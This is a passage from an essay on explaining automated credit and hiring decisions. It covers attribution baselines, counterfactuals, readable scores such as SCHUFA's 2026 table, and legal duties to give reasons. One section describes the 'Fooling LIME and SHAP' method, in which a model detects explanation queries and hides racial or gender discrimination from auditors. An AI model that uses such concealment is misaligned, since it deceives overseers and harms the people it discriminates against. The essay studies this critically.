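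A lender that could choose the baseline after each refusal could also choose which reason to give. If an applicant disputed the 60% utilisation figure, the lender could choose a comparison that ranked credit history first, and the explanation would then open with something the applicant could not challenge. Someone with the authority to set the baseline therefore has to do so before refusals go out, and the decision record should show who set it and why. US rules on credit notices describe more than one acceptable comparison group, so lenders still have a choice.

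A hiring audit may need a different baseline from a loan notice. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each candidate with a member of the group that the system favours. It argues against an average baseline because a decision could then appear biased even if it used no protected information. This cannot happen with the paper's linear model, where an input with zero weight contributes nothing whatever the baseline. The paper also gives a better reason for using the favoured group, which is that an auditor wants to know whether the candidate would have fared better as a member of that group.

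### Other choices that change the answer

The developer also has to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that attributions for the probability, the log-odds and the yes-or-no decision can differ in sign and in their most important input. In the loan example, the average applicant scores 2.1 and the threshold is 1. Switching utilisation alone lowers the score to 0.6, and switching history alone lowers it to 0.9, so either change turns approval into refusal. Switching income alone leaves the score at 1.7, which still passes. The decision therefore changes as soon as either utilisation or history switches, so the two share the refusal equally and income gets no share. Starting from the barely approved applicant gives the same even split. For this refusal, explaining the decision rather than the score removes the conflict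 between the two baselines, but it also hides the fact that, measured from the average applicant, utilisation lowered the score more than history did.

The way an input is represented can change its measured influence. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a hypothetical lending case in which grouping ages into "under 50" lowers the apparent importance of age. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured the size of such effects by training a model to predict income from census data, then replacing exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands without retraining it. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people in the test. But for between 45% and 94% of them, depending on the bands, age's SHAP value changed by a large amount while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking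 of inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

That result is fairly reassuring for a notice that lists only the leading reasons, but less so for an auditor who reads the size of the figure as a measure of how much age mattered. Patel also repeated each explanation without changing anything, and LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. In four of the six ways of grouping ages, the change in LIME's figure for age was no larger than this random variation, so a deployer that files the result of a single LIME run may be recording noise.

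*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It recommends that researchers report those assumptions with their results, and it provides a ten-item checklist for doing so. Unless a lender reports the baseline it used to explain a refused loan, nobody outside the lender can tell that there was a choice of baselines, although reporting doesn't settle which one is right.

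### Correlated inputs and retrained models

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and retraining can change which of two correlated inputs ranks as more influential. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, often give a model much the same information, and small chance differences in training decide which it relies on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if equally good models rank two such inputs in opposite orders, no method can rank all the inputs, accurately reflect each model and give the same ranking after retraining. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

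Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which reduces reversals to below 1% and reports equally important inputs as tied. This suits a developer who wants to know which inputs matter in general, and their result concerns such overall rankings rather than explanations of single cases. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of the 25 models scored the application. Averaging in the other 24 would make the explanation more stable but could misstate how the application was scored.

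On Taiwanese credit card data, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest predictors kept fairly stable ranks from one model to the next, while the ranks of the others varied a good deal. The paper advises caution about citing a highly ranked but unstable input as a reason for refusing credit.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give different answers about the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. It also compares six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was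 generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Two of the six report slopes, and they agreed with each other. Two others multiply slopes by the input's value or by its distance from a baseline, and they agreed with each other but not with the first pair. In the loan example, ranking by raw slopes puts history first, while comparing with the average applicant puts utilisation first, and neither ranking is wrong. But practitioners seldom resolved disagreements by asking which question they needed to answer. In an online study of about two dozen data scientists, 86% of responses came from participants who either used an arbitrary rule,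 such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that tests of which explanation is more faithful to the model also disagree. One common test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Suppose the explanation of the refusal is "high utilisation", and removed inputs are replaced with the average applicant's values. Keeping only the refused applicant's utilisation gives a score of 0.6, which is still a refusal, so the explanation passes the first test. Replacing only utilisation gives a score of 0.5, which is also a refusal, so the explanation fails the second test.

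Shanklin and colleagues proved that these tests, and a third that checks predicted changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in credit notices and found that the explanation's purpose settled some of the choices but left others open. An auditor who reads that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" should therefore ask which test was used.

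### Hiding a forbidden input

The discussion so far has assumed an honest lender. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered one that wants to discriminate and still pass inspection. Both methods query the model with altered files, many of which look unlike any real applicant's. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these files, then built models that used a harmless feature to decide on them but decided purely by race or gender for real people. On three datasets covering criminal justice, crime rates and credit, LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations of these discriminatory models.

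The trick changes the explanation but not the decisions, so an auditor who compares refusal rates among real applicants could still find the pattern. Access to the model's code would also reveal the detector. The experiment is a strong argument against accepting attributions as the only evidence of fairness, especially if the lender runs the software itself. Researchers have continued to work on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). But a lender can also change an attribution without building a deceptive model, by regrouping ages or choosing a convenient baseline.

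### What an attribution cannot tell about nearby cases

People often read an attribution as advice. For example, an applicant who learns that income counted against them may conclude that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference can be unreliable. Its theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which treat each input on its own when the model merely adds up separate effects. Suppose someone uses these attributions to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any member of a reasonably flexible family, such as neural networks, no rule for making that decision from the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

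The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways close to the applicant. Further away, where the baseline lies, it adjusts each model just enough to make their attributions identical, so someone who has only the attribution cannot tell the models apart.

The theorem does not cover the lender's formula, because the formula is linear. Income contributed −0.4 when compared with an average €10,000 higher, and dividing −0.4 by the difference of −10, in thousands of euros, gives the formula's weight of 0.04. The sign alone is still a poor guide to how income affects the score. Income contributes −0.4 in one comparison and +0.2 in the other, although a higher income always raises this score.

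Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether their worst-case theorem matters in practice, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to guessing when they used it to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. They advise querying the model directly, which in this case means entering a higher income and looking at the score. Counterfactual explanations build on that idea.

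Later work has done more to confirm the problem than to solve it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs more models with misleading SHAP scores and argues that these scores can also mislead decision-makers. Constructed examples show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, so the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are better evidence for a deployer.

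### Training data and model internals

Dividing an output among inputs is less informative for a large language model, because its input may be thousands of words long and its behaviour depends heavily on what it learned in training. Training-data attribution is used to estimate which training examples shaped an output. Retraining the model without each example takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate how the output would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the output's theme rather than its wording. Developers can use a list of influential passages to look for bad data, but the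 list is an estimate and does not prove that a particular document caused a particular answer.

Other researchers inspect the calculation inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed a step and observed the effect. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is far from being able to routinely provide an explanation for every refused applicant.

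### From the model to the decision

An attribution with a stated baseline shows how the model's output differs from its output for the baseline, and how the method divides that difference among the inputs. It does not identify causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey point out that a causal reading needs further assumptions about how the data arose, which are rarely stated and even more rarely met. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the late payment had an account more than 24 years old, which counted as a disadvantage when the baseline was the random group. This happened because Sudjianto and Burakov had built an interaction into the simulated risks that made newer files safer among people who used much of their credit. The attribution described the model correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a long credit history makes people default.

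An attribution also does not show that the decision was correct, as the bureau's mistaken debt illustrates, or that the lender was justified in counting utilisation at all. It can expose something suspicious, such as a higher income lowering the score. But *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that even then, LIME reveals at most an error somewhere near the person's case, which is weak ground for overturning this particular refusal.

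## Showing what would have changed the result

The refused applicant's score of −1 was 2 points below the lender's threshold. Each percentage point of credit utilisation lowers the score by 0.05, so utilisation of 20% instead of 60% would have raised it to the threshold. So would a credit history of 14 years instead of 4, at 0.2 points a year, or an income of €80,000 instead of €30,000, at 0.04 points per thousand euros. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result.

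A layperson can follow a statement of what would have changed the result without knowing what log-odds are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements as a standard form of explanation. In their example, someone was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They wanted organisations to give these explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part. They argued that this avoids having to explain the millions of variables inside a modern model, which few people could follow and companies don't want to reveal.

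### Searching for the nearest change

The lender's formula is a sum, so finding a counterfactual takes only a division. For a model with curves and interactions, software has to search. Wachter and colleagues set the search up as

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for that copy, and y′ is the output the applicant needs, here 1. The squared term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows as they move apart. The distance d measures how much the altered file differs from the real one, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Training instead holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Some searches stop at a solution that is better only than those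 close to it, so the software starts from several random points. It keeps the solution nearest to the real file and can offer the others as alternatives.

The distance has to compare euros with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. To calculate it, the developer takes the distance of each person in the data from the median value, then takes the median of those distances. An input that varies widely between people can then change a lot and still count as a small step.

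Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's past applicants is 16 percentage points for utilisation, 5 years for history and €10,000 for income. The distances of the three counterfactuals are then 40/16 = 2.5 for utilisation, 10/5 = 2 for history and 50/10 = 5 for income, so the nearest is the one with ten more years of history. Lowering utilisation by 20 points and adding 5 years of history gives a distance of 2.25, which is more than changing history alone. This measure tends to favour changing few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. But if the lender had measured the spread only among young borrowers, whose histories might have a deviation of just 2.5 years, the history distance would be 4 and the utilisation counterfactual would be the nearest.

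Other measures give stranger results. The simplest adds up the squares of the raw differences. For the loan file, the resulting advice is to earn about €1,800 more, cut utilisation by 2 points and add nine years of history. If the lender counts history in months instead of years, the advice becomes to earn €18,300 more, cut utilisation by 23 points and add eight months of history.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have given a slightly above-average student an average prediction. With race fixed at one of its two real values, the measure based on raw squared distances lowered the student's grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. For another student, it gave a grade average of −1.6. The measure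 based on median deviations kept the first student's grade average the same and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

### Who chooses among the true answers

All three statements about the refused loan are true, and so are countless combinations, such as a utilisation of 40% with nine years of history, or an income of €40,000 with a utilisation of 28%. The applicant will probably see one or two of them, and the lender or its developer decides which, often by choosing a distance measure unknown outside the organisation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) notes that even the assumption that a sensible measure exists is contentious.

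A short counterfactual also doesn't specify how to make the change. An applicant who owes €6,000 on a card with a €10,000 limit can reach 20% utilization by paying off €4,000 or by persuading the card company to raise the limit to €30,000. Both have the same effect in the formula, but a lender that also sells credit cards might prefer to recommend the higher limit.

Some answers are useless as advice. Nobody can acquire ten years of credit history by next month, and few people can raise their income from €30,000 to €80,000 to qualify for a loan. Huang and Grote argue that advice offers recourse only if the person can act on it and can choose among options that differ in cost and time. A carer with no spare income might prefer a slow route, while someone with savings might pay off the card immediately.

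A developer can stop the software from changing certain inputs, such as age or race. This makes the advice more practical but can hide evidence that a prediction depended on those inputs. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's prediction for them depended on race. If the developers had locked that input, the software would have returned sensible study advice instead. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part. An organisation therefore needs an unrestricted search for its own audits, even if it sends applicants only the changes they can make.

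The method also changes one input while holding the others fixed, which people often can't do. An applicant who pays off an old card and then closes it may shorten the credit history that the model counts. Wachter and colleagues left out such connections deliberately because a reliable causal model is hard to build and harder to explain. They add that a counterfactual can point people to figures in their file that may be wrong, and a single figure can be wrong on its own. This is a good defence of leaving out the connections when people are checking their data, although whether a counterfactual can help prove an error is a separate question. The defence is much weaker when someone is planning the next two years around the lender's advice.

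Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose which alternative values to enter and see the result, a limited number of times. An applicant could then ask about the change that matters to them, such as whether paying off €2,000 would be enough if their income were slightly higher. The limit also helps protect the lender's formula, since four well-chosen queries would reveal all of it if the lender returned the score each time.

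### When the advice expires

A counterfactual describes the model that made the decision, but the lender may use a different model for the applicant's next application. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying the card down to 20% and has five years of history by then. Under the old formula, the score would be 1.2 and the lender would approve the loan. But if the lender has retrained the model so that each year of history adds 0.15 instead of 0.2, the score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.75 = 0.95, and the lender refuses again, although the applicant did exactly what the letter advised. Raising the threshold above 1.2 would have the same effect without any change to the model.

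Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to this because the search finds the smallest sufficient change, which leaves the applicant right on the threshold. One remedy is to add a margin. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, designed a search for changes that still succeed after the model shifts somewhat. For the loan, advice to reach 15% would have survived the retraining, with a score of 1.2. The margin costs the applicant another €500 of repayment, which is unnecessary if the model doesn't change. The lender could instead bear the risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, provided that nothing else in the file gets worse.

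The advice also fails if the refusal had a second cause. A counterfactual calculated from the score alone leaves out business rules, so a rule may still block the loan even if the applicant reaches 20%.

### Models that people can read

People can work out for themselves what would have changed a result if the model is simple enough to publish and understand. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that developers should build such models from the start. An interpretable model, such as a points table or a short list of rules, has a form that lets people follow how it reaches a result. In Rudin's view, a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the affected person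 cannot know which.

Rudin takes her example from American courts, which have used COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The program CORELS produced a rule list that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts none. A defendant can check the outcome in seconds and see that the rule treats young men more harshly than young women. A readable rule can still be unfair, but people can identify the specific part they object to.

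Readable models also help developers find mistakes. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals had given those patients more intensive care, so they had died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma. Because the model showed each factor's effect separately, doctors could spot the asthma effect and remove it.

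Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or number of earlier offences, many different models usually predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This challenges many developers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. Kruschel and colleagues tested that assumption in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by comparing seven kinds of additive model, which add up separate effects, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets of this type. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

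More recent opaque models may reopen a gap in accuracy. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes a neural network that outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Large lenders hold far more records than that, so the result is less relevant to them than to a small clinic or housing association. Rudin's argument depends on meaningful columns, so it is much weaker for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little.

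The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model instead of an opaque one depends on the data, and a deployer can measure it by fitting both. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good interpretable one exists, or at least making developers report how well the interpretable alternative performs. The reporting rule would be useful even when the opaque model is more accurate. If the opaque model were one percentage point more accurate over 100,000 loan applications, it would misjudge 1,000 fewer of them, and a regulator could weigh that number against the errors that applicants would catch if they could read the interpretable model.

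### SCHUFA's points table

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has tried publishing a readable score nationwide. It holds data on about 68 million people, and its scores affect whether they can get loans, phone contracts and flats. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, on 17 March 2026 it launched a score with 12 criteria to replace scores drawn from about 250 data points. Another account puts the earlier number at about 100. The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

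*Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) reproduces the points for each criterion. The last two columns below apply them to an invented person with old bank and card contracts who moves house after over 20 years at one address.

| Criterion | Possible points | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100–264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 69 | 69 |
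| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 94 | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | 36 | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 117 | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 99 | 99 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 | 61 |
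| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | 9 | 9 |
| Property loan | 0–55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | 934 | 840 |

The move lowers this person's score by 94 points, which can be seen without a feature attribution. The table also gives counterfactuals directly. Someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100 points on the first line, 135 a year later and 152 after two years. SCHUFA calculates no score while a debt remains open.

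Many decisions still don't use SCHUFA's new score. In March 2026, about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one. SCHUFA says these include only eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use the new score by the end of 2026. The older scores remain available until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch.

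SCHUFA has also offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and some large customers can obtain extra data from a pool of 40 criteria. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises these findings by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. That is fair, but a mortgage applicant who adds up the 12 criteria may still calculate a score that the bank did not use.

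### What people still could not see

In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, an analysis of complaints about the new score. It draws on case descriptions that vzbv's advice centres collected from March to May. People reported that their scores had fallen although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. Some who asked why got only general information about the procedure, and one got no answer. Others objected to losing points for changing to a cheaper bank or phone provider, and one asked what a flat had to do with finances.

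The advice centres had selected particularly striking cases, and vzbv states that these cases do not show how often such problems occur. SCHUFA's own figures give a better idea of scale for one of the complaints. Huertas reports that, according to the company, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class after the change, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down.

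These people could not have learned from a published points table why their scores fell. The table explains the new score, but the fall was the difference between that score and an old one whose formula SCHUFA had kept secret. The two scales don't match either, so an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points. A change of model is the simplest way for advice to expire. One man told his advice centre that the old system had upgraded him a day before the new one sharply lowered his score.

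Other complainants want a justification rather than a calculation. The table shows that time at an address is worth up to 94 points, but not whether people who move default more often or, if they do, whether it is right to count moving against them. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts was unhappy with a score of 695. He could see from the list of criteria that none covers savings and still think the list is a poor one.

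SCHUFA has answered several criticisms of this kind, though not these individual cases. It told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, that the result does not depend only on the oldest account or address, and that the new score can improve quickly. It maintains that the score still predicts defaults well and that tests by corporate customers confirmed this. Huertas gives no accuracy figure for this claim and advises lenders to check whether 12 criteria are enough for them. The answer about young people is partly convincing, since two-thirds would be unlikely to score that well if the system generally penalized youth. But it doesn't address vzbv's case of a 22-year-old who lost points for short contracts and no borrowing history.

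Someone with 840 points also cannot tell from SCHUFA's table whether they will get a loan, or how many more points they would need, because lenders set their own thresholds and banks may add income and spending to the calculation. Disputes over how much SCHUFA must disclose are still before the German courts.

### Whether published criteria invite gaming

Credit bureaus have long cited manipulation as a reason for secrecy. Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) reported that in 2022 SCHUFA named the factors in its score but withheld the exact formula, officially to prevent manipulation. The worry is reasonable, because an input predicts repayment only while it reflects how people normally behave. If everyone learns to produce a good value, the input no longer separates safe borrowers from risky ones.

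How serious this is depends on how hard it is to change an input. SCHUFA's table gives the most points for having no payment problems, which people earn by paying their bills. Points for time at an address take 20 years to reach their maximum. A few items are easier to influence. For example, SCHUFA counts several bank enquiries within 28 days as one, so a person who knows this can make all their applications within that period. This only spares them a penalty for comparing offers, as SCHUFA intended. Huertas lists "influenceability" among the score's four guiding principles, so SCHUFA now promotes some of the influence over scores that it used to guard against.

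The invented lender is easier to fool. An applicant who knows which day the bureau records card balances could borrow €2,000 from a relative, pay it onto a card with a €10,000 limit the day before, and draw it out again the day after. Utilisation would fall by 20 points and the score would rise by 1, with no change in the risk. If many applicants did this, the lender might raise its threshold from 1 to 2. It would then refuse an honest applicant with a score of 1.5 who has no relative to borrow from. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) shows that a stricter threshold burdens people who deserved approval anyway, and sometimes burdens disadvantaged groups more.

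Keeping the rule secret would not reliably protect that honest applicant, because people with good advisers may learn the trick anyway. The lender would do better to change the measurement, for instance by averaging the card balance over six months. Borrowing from a relative for one night would then barely help, but actually paying down the card still would. The lender could then publish the rule.

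Published criteria can also change the behaviour of those who have no wish to cheat. Some people in vzbv's cases felt forced to consider their score before changing provider or signing a contract. Someone who stays with an expensive bank to protect the age of an account loses money every month and becomes no better at repaying a loan. Hiding the criteria would relieve that pressure only by leaving people unaware that switching could lower their score. A bureau can remove the pressure by dropping any criterion that rewards staying with a provider and adds little to the accuracy of its predictions.

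## Reasons for a decision and accounts written afterwards

A person who loses 94 points for moving house can see from SCHUFA's table how the score came about and still have no reason to accept it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes what happened inside the system, while a justification uses an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical norm, to argue that the result is acceptable. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, makes a similar distinction in English law between how a public body made a decision and why, and warns that public bodies may come up with their justifications afterwards.

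Tajouri and colleagues think a justification succeeds if the person can accept the reasons after considering them, even when the result is unwelcome. They don't think it needs an outside norm. They apply this view to French university admissions, where more than 20,000 applicants a year appeal against refusals. The ministry can show that its matching algorithm complies with the law, but that does little to persuade applicants who believe that good students deserve the course they chose. One head of a psychology department defended selecting by grades instead of motivation as "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". That may well be the true reason, but few universities would give it in a letter to applicants.

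Acceptance is a risky test of an explanation because, as Tajouri and colleagues concede, an organisation may give reasons that people will accept instead of its real ones. In their example, a company rejects every job applicant from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many applicants might find that reasonable, even though the company is using addresses to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates.

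### What the lender would have to justify

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that its credit policy protects borrowers from risks they cannot bear, and that it set its threshold using statistical models and regulatory guidelines. Tajouri and colleagues offer a similar statement as a justification for refusing a loan. This is the right kind of answer, but the lender mentions evidence without giving any. To defend the refusal properly, it would need correct facts, a rule, evidence that the inputs predict repayment, reasons for the threshold, and the authority to decide.

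A factual error doesn't always change the result. The applicant appeared to owe €6,000 on a card with a €10,000 limit. If the applicant had already paid off €2,000 of that, the true utilisation was 40% and the correct score was 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.8 = 0. The lender would still have refused, but the shortfall would have been smaller than the one it reported. If the applicant had already paid off €4,000, the correct score was 1 and the refusal was wrong.

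The lender must have had the rule in force at the time, and the rule must have covered this kind of loan. Here it consists of the formula, the threshold of 1 and any business rules.

The formula's weight of −0.05 is based on the claim that people who use more of their available credit repay less often. The lender can test this by comparing the repayment rate at each score with the formula's prediction, but it has few repayment records for people like those it refuses. Its figure of 27% for this applicant is therefore an extrapolation from better-scoring borrowers, unless it has deliberately lent to some low scorers to see how often they repay. Huang and Grote argue that developers and deployers should have to prove a model reliable, since ordinary applicants lack the expertise to test it. They also warn that the outcome a developer measures can differ from the one that matters. For example,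 health costs are a poor measure of health needs. A lender that counted one late instalment as a failure to repay would make a similar mistake.

To defend the threshold, the lender has to compare two kinds of error. If a repaid loan earns it G and an unpaid one costs it L, lending to someone with a probability p of repaying breaks even when

p × G = (1 − p) × L

The odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), must therefore equal L / G. The score is the natural logarithm of those odds, so the lender can defend a threshold of 1 commercially if L / G is e, which means an unpaid loan costs it about 2.7 times what a repaid one earns. If an unpaid loan cost ten times what a repaid one earns, the threshold should be about 2.3, and if the two amounts were equal, it should be 0.

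Neither G nor L includes what applicants who would have repaid lose when the lender refuses them. If 100 people score just under 1, the lender refuses all of them, although about 73 would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues regard deciding how much error of this kind to accept as an ethical choice. Better data would make the estimate of 73 more precise but could not settle whether that is too many people to refuse.

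Authority is a separate matter. If an analyst raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1 without approval, an applicant who scored 0.8 has grounds for complaint even if the new threshold is better. It may also be unclear who made the decision. Cobbe notes that English law may need a way for the official named as the decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

A feature attribution supplies none of these five elements, since it takes both the file and the weights as given. A counterfactual does slightly better. It can tell an applicant that a utilisation of 20% would have been enough, which reveals one point on the lender's boundary and so part of the rule. But neither method explains why the lender drew the boundary there. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people who want to contest a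 decision need to see its rationale as well as the system.

Providing that rationale need not be very expensive. Huang and Grote take justification to concern whether the model should be used at all, for everyone it affects. On that view, the lender can prepare its evidence and its defence of the threshold once, then check the facts and the application of the rule in each case. They acknowledge an opposing view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Both views seem partly right in the loan case, since a refusal based on a debt the applicant no longer owes is unjustified however well the model has been validated.

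### Reasons relied on at the time

A lender could wait until the applicant complained before putting all of this together. Administrative law has a rule against public bodies doing that. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency's record shows it acted on. The SEC, which regulates financial markets, then reconsidered the case and reached the same result on new grounds. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

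The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents* (2020), on the government's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. The Department of Homeland Security had given brief reasons in 2017 and fuller ones the following year, when the decision was already before the courts. As Brandes recounts, the Court allowed an agency to elaborate later on its original reasons, but not to add new ones. An agency that wants to rely on new reasons has to take a new decision. The Court explained that this keeps agencies accountable and spares the people who challenge them from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

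These cases bind federal agencies, not private lenders, but their test is useful for any high-impact decision. Under it, if the lender refused the applicant for high utilisation, it could later produce repayment figures to show why utilisation matters. But if its lawyers then noticed that the applicant had changed jobs twice in a year, it could not use that to defend the refusal, even if frequent job changes predict missed payments, because nobody considered them at the time. Anyone who searches a long enough file for something unfavourable will usually find it, so a reason found this way is weak evidence that the lender treated the applicant properly.

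Muralidharan and Savulescu argue instead that fairness, trust and contestability depend less on openness about how an algorithm works than on its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. A sound argument discovered after the decision could meet that standard. That may be enough for a diagnosis, but it is less convincing for a loan, because a lender allowed to replace each reason the applicant disproves could keep refusing the loan.

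European Union law also requires reasons for the EU's legal acts, under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and for its administration's decisions, under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a statement of reasons must clearly disclose the reasoning the institution followed. The Court treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

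### Bad reasons for a good decision

The *Chenery* case shows why courts treat inadequate reasons and a wrong decision as separate defects. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's first order because of its reasons, then upheld a second order with the same outcome. An inadequate statement of reasons leaves the person affected, and any court, unable to find out whether the decision was wrong, but it doesn't prove that it was.

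In an English case quoted on the legal blog Focus on Regulation, a minister had to decide whether certain safeguards for a group of traders were adequate. The judge accepted that the minister might have had perfectly good reasons for thinking so, but "we do not know what they were". That was enough to find that the traders had suffered substantial prejudice. In English courts, the duty to give reasons is meant to let the losing party know why they lost and consider whether to appeal, as Hill (2026) notes in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*.

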